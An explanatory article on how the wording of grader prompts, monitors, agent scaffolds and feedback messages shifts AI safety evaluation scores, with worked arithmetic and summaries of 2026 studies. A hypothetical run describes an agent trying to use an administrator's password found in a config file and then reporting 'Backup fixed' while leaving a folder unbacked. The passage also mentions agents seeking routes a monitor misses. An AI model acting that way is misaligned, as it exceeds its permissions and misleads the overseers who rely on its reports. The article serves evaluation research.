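# How the wording of graders, monitors and feedback affects AI safety evaluations

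## How can wording change a safety score?

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something harmful, such as explaining how to commit a crime or deleting files it had no permission to touch. These models are large language models, which take in text and produce text. People direct them with a prompt, which is a set of written instructions that comes before the material to work on. One evaluation can produce thousands of responses, and when the model works as an agent, running commands and using software tools on its own, a single record can be many pages long. AI labs therefore use other language models to do much of the reading, and someone has to write prompts for those models too.

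A safety score depends on both the tested model's behaviour and the instructions people wrote for the models that monitor and grade it. A lab can get a different score by rewording those instructions, even if the tested model hasn't changed.

Researchers first encountered the effect of wording in capability tests, which measure what a model can do. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines prompt sensitivity as how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its prompt, and cites Sclar and colleagues (2024) for the finding that even a change of formatting can alter the answers. Meanwhile, researchers began using language models as graders. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) credits two 2023 projects, MT-Bench and G-Eval, with helping to establish this practice at scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*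 (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-processing papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as a grader explicitly validated it against human judgement. Safety researchers adopted model graders along with the habit of using one fixed prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) reworded the grader's prompt on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and one model's measured rate of harm changed by 24.2 percentage points.

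### From the task to the score

In a hypothetical example, a lab wants to know whether a coding agent stays within its permissions. It runs the test in Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

The lab's staff write a task prompt telling the agent to find out why the nightly backup is failing and fix it. They could add a line against using other people's credentials, but they leave it out because they want to see what the agent does without that instruction.

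The tested model runs inside an agent scaffold, the program and prompts that split its task, call tools and combine its answers. Inspect's standard scaffold includes its own text, which UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* prints in full. The opening line describes the model as an assistant "attempting to submit the best possible answer". Whenever the model stops calling tools, the scaffold sends a message asking it to continue "using your best judgement". UK AISI wrote that message for models that forget to call a tool or submit their answer. In a test of permissions, an agent that pauses because it is unsure what it is allowed to access gets the same message, which may encourage it to go ahead.

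In the made-up run, the agent finds that the backup account cannot open one folder. It also finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and proposes a command that uses it.

A monitor now checks the proposal and rejects it. A monitor is a model that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags misconduct, and one that can block an action before it happens, as this one can, is called a guard. People wrote the description of misconduct in its prompt and decided how much of the record it sees. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* lists five decisions that an automated reviewer of commands in Inspect can return: approve, modify, reject, escalate to the next reviewer, or end the run.

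The feedback wrapper is the text that carries a monitor's or critic's verdict back to the agent. Inspect reports the rejection with an explanation, and whoever builds the reviewer decides what the explanation contains. The same decision could come with "Outside the scope of this task" or "Security violation, logged". An agent might respond to the milder phrase by asking for access, and to the harsher one by giving up or looking for a route that the reviewer will miss. This agent stops trying to use the password, backs up everything except the locked folder, and submits the answer "Backup fixed".

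The grader, a language model that scores finished outputs, comes last. It works from a grader template, which is fixed text containing a role, instructions, a rubric, examples and an output format. If the template has the grader check whether the agent used credentials without authorisation, the transcript passes because the guard stopped the agent, but the same transcript fails if the grader has to check whether the agent *tried* to use them. The score also depends on a less visible setting, which controls how much of the transcript the grader sees. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect shows its grader the original task and the final answer by default, and includes the full message history only if the user switches that option on. With the default, this grader would see a request to fix a backup and the words "Backup fixed", but nothing about a password.

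A program then extracts the grade from the grader's reply and combines the grades from all the runs into one number. UK AISI describes metrics that compute the percentage of correct grades or an average on a continuous scale. A partly right answer can count as half, and a reply without a readable grade is excluded from the total. The main result reported in a safety test is usually the harmful-response rate, the share of a tested model's responses that a grader labels harmful.

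| Stage | Text or setting that somebody chose | What a rewording can change |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | The request and any rules in it | The agent's behaviour |
| Agent scaffold | Standing instructions, "carry on" messages, tool descriptions | The agent's behaviour |
| Monitor | Definition of misconduct, amount of the record on view | The reading of the behaviour; with a guard, the behaviour too |
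| Feedback wrapper | Wording of the verdict and the reason for it | The agent's behaviour |
| Grader | Role, rubric, examples, output format, amount of the record on view | The reading of the behaviour |
| Reported score | Rule for extracting grades, treatment of partial and unreadable ones | The reading of the behaviour |

Labs don't write all of this text themselves. Inspect's default grading prompts are now about 150 tokens (word fragments) longer than in earlier versions, after UK AISI added protection against responses that try to steer their own grade. A lab that updates the software and keeps the defaults therefore gets a new grader template.

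### Changed behaviour and changed readings

A lab can test whether a grader template changed the score by grading saved transcripts again with different wording. The transcripts are fixed, so any change in the score comes from the grader. Some of that change may be chance, because graders often run with a setting that lets their answers vary, and UK AISI warns that borderline grades can differ from one run to the next. Saved transcripts can't show the effect of changing a task prompt, a scaffold message or a feedback wrapper, so the lab has to run the agent again. Both tests are ablations, in which the lab removes or changes one component and holds the rest fixed to see what that component does.

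The prompt of a monitor that only keeps a log affects just the measurement, but if the monitor can block actions, its prompt also affects what the agent does next. A grader's wording can affect behaviour too. Inspect's scaffold can allow several attempts at a task, and after a failed attempt the agent gets a message that the user can rewrite. The task's own scorer decides what counts as a failure, so if that scorer is a model, the wording of its template affects the agent's behaviour.

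*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports a large controlled experiment on model behaviour. It held the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation. The prompts came from eight families, including "refuse", "clarify" and "answer", at three levels of clarity, and were tested on 13 models. A refusal rate reflects both how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones and how willing it is to refuse anything, so the experiment measured these separately. Prompt family had a much larger effect on willingness to refuse than on the ability to tell requests apart. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after removing the variation explained by other factors, was 0.286 for willingness and 0.080 for the ability to tell requests apart. All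 13 models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts than under "answer" prompts.

The evidence is thinner for the strongest systems, because the three proprietary models each received only 28 to 30 requests. To sort the replies, Gupta and Tanwisuth used a small model as a grader, showed it only the response, and combined its labels from three wordings of its prompt. They point out that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal. In such an evaluation, a system prompt that made a model ask more clarifying questions would seem to make it more cautious.

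### The arithmetic of misreading

A grader can miss harm, and it can see harm where there is none. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful cases that a grader or monitor flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. With the true rate of harm, these determine what the lab will measure:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

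Fiedler gives this formula for graders that return yes or no. The first product counts the harmful responses the grader catches, and the second adds the harmless ones it flags by mistake. If a tested model with a true harmful rate of 10% produces 1,000 responses, 100 of them are harmful.

| | Original wording | Stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
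| Flags on the 100 harmful responses | 90 | 95 |
| Flags on the 900 harmless responses | 45 | 180 |
| Measured harmful-response rate | 13.5% | 27.5% |

The stricter wording doubles the measured rate, but almost all of the increase is false flags. It flags five more harmful responses than the original wording and 135 more harmless ones, so the share of flags that are false rises from a third to nearly two thirds.

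Rearranging the formula makes the distortion easier to see:

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first term is the lowest possible score, so a tested model that never did anything harmful would still score 5% with the original wording and 20% with the stricter one. The last bracket is Youden's J, which Fiedler uses to measure a grader's quality. It is 0.85 for the original wording and 0.75 for the stricter one, so a real improvement of 10 percentage points in the tested model would be measured as 8.5 points with the original wording and 7.5 with the stricter one.

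The floor matters most for models that are already fairly safe. At a true rate of 1%, the two wordings produce reported rates of about 5.9% and 20.8%, and even with the original wording about 85% of the flags are false. Graders can also understate harm, which happens with the original wording once the true rate exceeds one third. A lab with human labels for a sample of responses can use the formula to estimate the true rate from the reported rate.

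Wording can also change the definition of harm, which everything above assumes is fixed. In the backup case, "used credentials" and "tried to use credentials" are different definitions, and a grader could apply either one perfectly. A lab that switches from one to the other is measuring a different true rate, so estimating the grader's errors will not reconcile the two scores.

### Why a near-synonym can move the result

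It is less obvious why a rewording that keeps the meaning should alter a grader's error rates. Liu and Chu offer part of an explanation. A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, a hidden state, and transforms it layer by layer until it yields a probability for each possible next token. Liu and Chu took two prompts with the same meaning and hidden states h₀ and h₁. With a first-order approximation they derived a ceiling on how far apart the probabilities p₀ and p₁ of a given next token can be:

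|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how much the log-probability changes with a small change in the hidden state. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from close to zero to about 70 across the layers. A high upper bound on the difference in log-probability doesn't guarantee a large difference, so Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and the prompt sensitivity fell. None of their models had more than four billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the account applies to the much larger models used as graders today.

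A small shift in probability changes a verdict only when the grader was already close to the threshold between verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared a template that opened "You are an impartial judge" with one that asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. The second template generally gave less consistent verdicts, particularly on questions that were borderline under the first, though the comparison covered only ten questions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same pattern on a larger set. When they varied how detailed the grader's prompt was, 2.5% of verdicts flipped on average, but 17.5% flipped among the items on which their graders disagreed most. The answer format affects how many of these shifts a lab notices. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a yes/no format records a less confident yes as the same yes, while on a five-point scale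 the same drop in confidence can move the answer to a different score, which counts as a changed verdict.

Sensitivity and specificity are therefore properties of a model and a prompt together. *The Coin Flip Judge?* calls what it studies a "model-prompt pair". *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and treats a grader prompt with rewritten sentences or a reordered rubric as a new measuring instrument, which needs its own reliability check. It treats typos, line breaks and single-word synonyms as noise that a sound instrument should withstand. In practice, it is hard to tell which kind of change a rewording is. Zhang's templates that called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced higher rates of harm than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". Few people would have guessed from reading the templates which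 were stricter, though other phrases differed too, so the job title may not be the cause.

### Strictness and discrimination

A grader can become stricter without getting worse at distinguishing harmful responses from harmless ones. In a simple model, a grader gives each response an internal harmfulness score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful responses but also flags more harmless ones. This changes the grader's operating point, which is its combination of sensitivity and false-positive rate. Discrimination is how well the grader ranks worse cases above better ones, regardless of the threshold. It declines when the scores of harmful and harmless responses overlap more.

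Signal detection theory, a framework that Gupta and Tanwisuth also used, puts a number on each:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means the grader discriminates better, and a lower c means it flags more readily.

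In the worked example, the original wording has a discrimination (d′) of about 2.9 and a threshold (c) of 0.2. The stricter wording has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of −0.4, so it moved the threshold and also reduced discrimination. If it had only moved the threshold, to a false-positive rate of 20%, its sensitivity would have risen to 0.98 and the measured rate would have been 27.8%, almost the same as the 27.5% it produced. A much weaker grader, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of about 0.92, would give the same 13.5% as the original wording while missing 40 of the 100 harmful responses. Evaluators need a set of cases with known answers to tell these graders apart, because the headline rate doesn't separate discrimination from threshold.

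Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a set in *Beyond Accuracy*. Five language models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke exactly one. Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and reviews fixed and varied the assistant's account of its own work, from none to a detailed walkthrough with claims of verification. When the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant's name, the detailed account raised the pooled false-positive rate from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity stayed at 99% or above and d′ hardly moved (2.42 without an account, 2.66 with the detailed one), while c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The drop in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 therefore reflects greater suspicion rather than a loss of skill.

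The effect varied widely between graders. With the most elaborate account, Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 96% of the correct recommendations, up from 58%. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The finding about d′ deserves some caution because the graders could always see the review that exposed each error and missed almost none of the errors, so discrimination had little room to fall.

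Whether the stricter operating point is a mistake depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worth using only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad. That ratio is hard to justify for restaurant tips, but it may well be reasonable for an agent with access to a company's servers, and a lab could choose such a setting on purpose. It becomes a problem when a lab ends up with the setting by accident and treats the higher rate as evidence about the tested model.

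A prompt can also shift the line by stating how common something is. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models with an ideal observer. When told that a category makes up 80% of the texts instead of 20%, this observer raises the log-odds of that answer by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. After the further training that turns base models into assistants, models in five of six families shifted by more than the ideal amount, by a factor that varied with the model and the wording. If a monitor's prompt says that most transcripts are harmless, the monitor may therefore become more lenient than that fact warrants.

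Accuracy alone does not show such shifts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 grader designs on 600 answers to hard exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the level of detail in the prompt barely affected it, but it did affect the kind of errors graders made. Wrong answers that the grader passed made up 81.3% of the mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. The correct labels came partly from a majority vote of the same graders, which makes the accuracy figure less reliable.

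### When errors differ between tested models

Labs often want a comparison, for instance whether a new model is safer than the last one. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, its false-positive floor cancels out:

measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The measured gap between two models is smaller than the true gap but keeps the same direction, provided the grader does better than chance. If model A has a true harmful rate of 10% and model B has one of 8%, the grader reports 13.5% and 11.8% with the original wording, and 27.5% and 26.0% with the stricter wording. The 2-point gap shrinks to 1.7 and 1.5 points, but B still scores as safer under both wordings.

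Now suppose that B often discusses a dangerous topic at length before declining to help, and that the grader with the original wording mistakes 10% of B's harmless responses for harmful ones, compared with 5% of A's. B's measured rate becomes 16.4%, so B ranks below A even though B is safer. A rewording can cause this reversal if it makes the grader stricter on a habit that only one of the models has. Grader errors do depend on style. Zhang cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in how a model wrote its output increased safety graders' miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points.

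Fiedler found that a grader reversed the ranking of two real models, in a test of accuracy rather than safety. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%. The grader, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the right option. Its raw verdicts gave Gemma 69.9% and Qwen 82.6%, so Gemma's true lead of 4.8pp became a deficit of 12.7pp. In the labelled sample, the grader recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. A second grader also reversed the order. Fiedler used a single template throughout, so wording did not cause this reversal, but a rewording that produced the same difference in sensitivity would have the same effect.

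A less obvious failure appears in the law questions from the same exam. Mistral Large estimated the gap between the two models at 2.5pp, close to the true gap of 2.6pp. But it estimated their accuracies at 72.3% and 69.8%, when the real figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. The gap was nearly right because it overestimated both accuracies by about 39pp.

A default in Inspect makes unequal grading errors likely. If the user doesn't name a grader, Inspect has the tested model grade its own answers. Two models in a comparison would then have different graders, each with its own sensitivity and specificity, even though the grading template is identical. UK AISI provides a setting that stops the run with an error when no grader is named.

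## How much does the grader's prompt change the measured rate of harm?

In Zhang's HarmBench experiment, published in April 2026, changing the grader's prompt changed the measured rate of harm by 2 to 24 percentage points, depending on the tested model. Zhang took one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 text requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded each response with each of 12 prompt templates, giving about 28,800 verdicts.

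Zhang wrote 12 templates for the grader's prompt. Half told the grader to split a response into individual claims and check each one, and the other half told it to judge the response as a whole against a rubric. Within each group, half the templates gave the grader an expert persona and the rest went straight to the instruction. Each of the four combinations had three versions, with seemingly trivial differences between them. For example, two of the whole-response templates without a persona began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric" and "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation". All 12 templates defined a response as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour, and harmless if it refuses, redirects the user or stays general.

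DeepSeek V3 had a harmful-response rate of 13.3% under the most lenient grader prompt template and 37.5% under the strictest, so a lab with a release cutoff between those figures could pass or fail the model by choosing the wording. GPT-4.1's rate varied less, from 3.2% to 5.2%.

About 4.6% of the grader's replies contained no readable verdict. Zhang calculated the gap between each model's lowest and highest rate with those replies left out, counted as harmless and counted as harmful. Counting them as harmless changed no model's gap by more than 0.3 points, so the table shows only the other two calculations. (DeepSeek V3's gap is 25.0 points here and 24.2 in the main results.)

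| Tested model | Gap in pp, unreadable replies left out | Gap in pp, unreadable replies counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| GLM-5 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Mean | 11.5 | 13.7 |

How unreadable replies are handled hardly matters for DeepSeek V3, but counting them as harmful more than doubles the gap for MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1. For a model with a low rate of harm, how these replies are handled can matter as much as the template's wording.

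Most of the variation in the measured rate of harm came from rewording alone. With the method and persona held fixed, the three versions of a template still produced rates up to 20.1 points apart. A lab that described its grader only by method and persona would therefore leave most of the variation unreported. Testing more templates could widen the 24.2-point gap between the lowest and highest results but could not narrow it.

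### Copyright requests and the gravest harms

The choice of template mainly affected the measured rate for copyright requests, which changed by 39.6 points. The rate changed by 4.3 points for chemical and biological weapons or drugs, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment.

Copyright requests also make up a quarter of the text requests in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which has 200 standard requests, 100 that come with background material and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. If the 39.6-point swing on copyright requests pools all six models, it moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. The mean swing across models was 11.5 points, so copyright may account for most of the average effect.

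Zhang's definition of harm fits these requests badly. Someone who asks for the text of a novel isn't looking for actionable information, and the grader has to decide whether a summary, a few accurate lines or a garbled imitation counts as harmful. It has to do this from memory, because it is given the request and the response but not the original work.

Mazeika and colleagues avoided this problem by grading copyright requests without a language model. They compared responses with hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the protected text and counted a violation only if the text appeared. For all other requests, they counted any clear attempt, even an unsuccessful one. A grader without the original text could apply either standard, and a small change in the prompt's wording may be enough to switch it from one to the other. Zhang didn't test this explanation.

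HarmBench's own grader for the remaining requests is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the task. Zhang's range therefore applies only when an evaluator replaces the benchmark's original graders with a general-purpose model and a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues created HarmBench partly to remove this kind of hidden choice. They had found that the number of tokens evaluators let a model generate could change the measured success of attacks by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512.

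Other evidence also suggests that graders disagree most where a request has no clear-cut answer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected responses from 13 open models to the requests in five safety benchmarks and scored every response with all five benchmarks' graders. On two sets of requests that benchmark designers had selected for specific, achievable tasks, the standard deviation of the unsafe rate across graders was about 11 points. On a set filtered for toxic language, it was about 20 points. For one benchmark's requests, the unsafe rate ranged from 97% with its own grader to 12% with another benchmark's. The graders differ in model, rubric and scale as well as wording, so the study can't isolate the effect of wording.

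Zhang's headline figure is therefore a poor guide to the gravest harms, on which the templates agreed much more closely. A difference of a few points can still matter for these harms. If a model gave dangerous biological help in 4% of cases under one template, a rise of 4.3 points under another would double the rate.

### Rankings

A lab that only wants to know which model is safer has less to worry about. Zhang compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

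τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six models form 15 pairs, so one swapped pair gives a tau of (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. The mean tau in Zhang's experiment was 0.89, which corresponds to slightly less than one swapped pair on average.

The swaps involved models in the middle of the ranking. When Zhang redrew the set of requests at random many times (bootstrapping), GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places in 83.6% of the redrawn sets. In the table above, Sonnet's rate moved by 16.7 points across the templates and GLM-5's by only 6.4, which may explain the swaps, since a stricter template can push Sonnet past GLM-5. Sonnet was also grading its own responses, which may have affected its rate.

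Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern when they changed both the requests and the graders. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest of the 13 models throughout, and two models whose refusal behaviour developers had deliberately removed stayed among the four least safe. A finance model in the middle of the ranking ranged over nine places. Stable rankings at the extremes are little help to a lab comparing two versions of its own model, because the two versions are likely to be close together.

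The main limit of Zhang's experiment is that nobody labelled the responses by hand. Without those labels, it shows that the templates produce different rates of harm, but not whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the true rate for DeepSeek V3. It also can't show whether the stricter templates only lowered the threshold for calling a response harmful or were also worse at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. The main results cover one grader and one benchmark, although a smaller test with three graders found that the choice of grader model added to the variation.

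### Why a repeat run is the baseline

Zhang ran each template once, so part of every gap could come from the grader's inconsistency. Evaluators usually try to prevent this, as Zhang did, by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that graders aren't fully consistent even at temperature zero with the model version fixed. Four graders compared pairs of chatbot answers ten times each under these settings. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Sonnet 4.6, the model Zhang used, was also one of the less consistent graders. When reruns of the same Sonnet model were compared, the candidates in its top three or top five differed about half the time. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences in how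 cloud servers process requests together, but didn't test this.

Random flips mostly cancel out in a total. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on the same benchmark, yet its top-ranked candidates were the same in all ten runs. For a rough estimate of the effect on Zhang's results, suppose 5% of 400 verdicts differ between two identical runs. Each of those 20 flips is as likely to add a harmful verdict as to remove one, so if the flips are independent, the typical net change is about √20, or 4.5 responses (1.1 percentage points). Among 12 identical runs, the lowest and highest rates would differ by about 2.6 points.

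DeepSeek V3's gap of 24.2 points, or about 97 responses, is far too large to be noise of this kind. GPT-4.1's gap of 2 points could be noise, although a grader probably changes its verdicts less often when a model gives few borderline responses. Repeat runs would be needed to tell whether wording affected GPT-4.1's score at all.

Noise matters more for individual verdicts. In the two-template comparison from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI graders each judged ten pairs of answers 20 times per template. The majority verdict changed with the template in 5 of the 20 combinations of grader and answer pair. In a larger set of 29 questions with a single template, the same graders departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of runs on average. A researcher who ran each template only once could not have told whether a changed verdict came from the template or from noise.

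Taking the majority of 20 runs removes most of the noise. By the study's estimate, that majority differs from the verdict of 50 runs about 3% of the time, so chance would explain roughly one change in 20 cases. The wording probably explains most of the five changes, but ten questions are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The study also deliberately used answers that were close in quality, which makes flips more likely. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for one grader and 7.9% for the other.

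### Subtracting a grader's disagreement with itself

*JudgeSense* builds the baseline into its design. It covers 25 graders and 880 items, and each grader judges each item four times: twice with one template and twice with a reworded one. The cost of rewording is a simple difference:

change in agreement = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical repeats

Rewording the templates reduced agreement on all four tasks. One pair of templates uses the questions "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a yes or no answer.

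| Task | Possible answers | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | −18.1 pp |
| Judge whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | −5.7 pp |
| Choose the better response | A or B | −4.5 pp |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 pp |

Much of the result for coherence comes from the five-point scale. Merging the ratings into high and low shrinks the loss to 7.4 points. *JudgeSense* treats anything under 2 points as too small to matter in practice. Models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the losses on coherence and factual correctness clearly exceed 2 points.

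These losses are much smaller than Zhang's largest gap, but the figures are not directly comparable. *JudgeSense* compares two wordings at a time, while Zhang's gap is between the highest and lowest results from 12 wordings, and Zhang's requests include the troublesome copyright items. *JudgeSense* has no tasks about harm and tests no OpenAI models, so its results are only indirect evidence about safety graders. Its templates passed an automated check for matching answer formats and vocabulary, but no independent reviewer confirmed that both wordings in each pair require the same judgement.

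Subtracting the baseline has a drawback: a noisy grader can look insensitive to wording. Suppose a grader calls a response harmful with probability p under one template and q under another. Two runs with the first template agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the second template works the same way with q. Runs with different templates agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting the average self-agreement from this leaves:

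change in agreement = −(p − q)²

If a rewording moves the probability that the grader labels a response harmful from 0 to 1, agreement falls by 100 points. If it moves that probability from 0.5 to 0.7 on every response, the measured rate of harm rises by 20 points but agreement falls by only 4. A lab therefore needs to check both the change in the rate and the number of extra flips.

For this reason, *JudgeSense* does not interpret results where a grader agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, which rules out 11 of its 98 results. The problem also appeared when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent program that processed items in batches. Its self-agreement on factual statements fell from 100% to 91%, and the apparent effect of rewording fell from 4.4 points to 1.0. The effect looked smaller because the baseline had dropped, not because Haiku had become more reliable, so a lab should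 measure the baseline in the same software it uses for grading.

Some graders refuse to answer, which further complicates the comparison. One Claude Sonnet model declined about a quarter of the calls in the relevance task, whose passages come from a collection of COVID-19 research, while other graders declined none. A safety grader is given far more sensitive material, and rewording the prompt could change which responses it grades.

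### Repeat runs with safety graders

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, applied the same subtraction to graders that read a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then return "safe" or "unsafe". They rewrote the policy by restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving exceptions to a separate section at the front. Three human annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning, so the evidence that the versions are equivalent is stronger than in *JudgeSense*. Weng and colleagues also ran the original prompt three times at temperature zero.

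| Grader | Flips with an identical prompt | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites | Extra flips, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

About 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and about 9% of Gemini 3 Flash's flipped after a rewrite (the sum of the first two columns of figures). The repeat runs show that Gemini is more sensitive to wording, because nearly all of its flips come from the rewrite, while most of GPT-5.4-mini's would happen without one.

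The extra flips also occurred in clear-cut cases. When Weng and colleagues looked only at records on which human labels agreed under both a strict and a lenient standard, the four smaller graders flipped more verdicts after a rewrite than on a repeat run. In one of these cases, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The grader called the record unsafe in every run with the original policy, then safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy. The original verdict was wrong, so a change in wording can correct an error as well as introduce one.

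GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale grader in the study, showed no extra flips overall. This is encouraging for labs that grade with their strongest models, but the result comes from one model tested on 200 records. A good result with one policy may also not carry over to another. Among the four smaller graders, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra flips with the main policy but the most with a second policy that Weng and colleagues wrote as a check.

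## Do graders follow the definition of harm, and do they work on new kinds of output?

A grader can pass a rewording test by ignoring its prompt, so labs also need to test whether its verdicts change when the prompt's meaning changes. DeepSeek V3.2 did badly on both tests. It reacted more than any other grader when Weng and colleagues merely moved a policy's exceptions, but when they weakened "must not" to "should avoid", it flipped no more verdicts than on a repeat run.

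### When the definition changes

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 graders a definition of harm and then changed it. Ten were general-purpose models and three were trained to classify safety. The original definition covered five categories, including self-harm, sexual content, and violence and hate, and allowed neutral information about most of them. Definition A made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Definition B made any mention of the five categories unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm. Human annotators had recorded the category and severity of each item, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under each definition.

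The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but the graders changed only about 5% on average. Removing the definition changed their accuracy by no more than about 2 points. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the graders mostly apply a boundary they learned in training, which happens to resemble the original definition. If so, a lab that checks its grader against human labels under an ordinary definition can't tell whether the grader uses the definition.

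The graders could follow unusual instructions when these didn't touch on real harm. Under a definition that made only ball sports unsafe, most of them classified more than 95% of texts about sports and other harmless topics correctly. The same definition also required them to call harmful requests safe, and the two Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got between 15% and 45% of these wrong. Developers may want a safety model to resist such an instruction, but this is a problem in a grader meant to apply a lab's own policy.

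Most of these results come from grading users' requests, but safety evaluations usually grade responses. Alloula and colleagues also tested graders on responses, and the graders lost less accuracy there. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Material | Original definition | Definition A | Definition B |
|---|---|---|---|
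| Multilingual requests | 67.2% | 57.5% | 54.1% |
| Multilingual requests with responses | 72.6% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| Requests with recent slang or events | 66.4% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| The same requests with responses | 65.7% | 66.8% | 62.1% |
| Responses from SORRY-Bench, a public refusal test | 78.2% | 80.2% | 73.2% |

For responses, the largest loss is 5 points, and definition A caused no loss on two of the three sets. SORRY-Bench has different categories, so its versions of A and B instead count whole categories of request as safe. A small loss doesn't prove that the graders adapted, because a grader that ignores a new definition loses few points if the definition changes few of the correct answers.

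When Alloula and colleagues removed every mention of safety and asked for "1" or "2" instead of a safe or unsafe verdict, the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new definition of harm. Balanced accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1% on multilingual requests under definition A, but fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing, on multilingual responses under definition B. A lab that tries neutral labels would have to test them on its own material.

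Graders did use new information when it filled a gap in their knowledge. On 194 English requests that involved slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.) Explanations taken from other requests hardly affected the score. Irrelevant text in the policy itself may have more effect. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and committee notes to a policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but its verdicts vary so much between identical runs that the added text probably explains only about a third of its flips.

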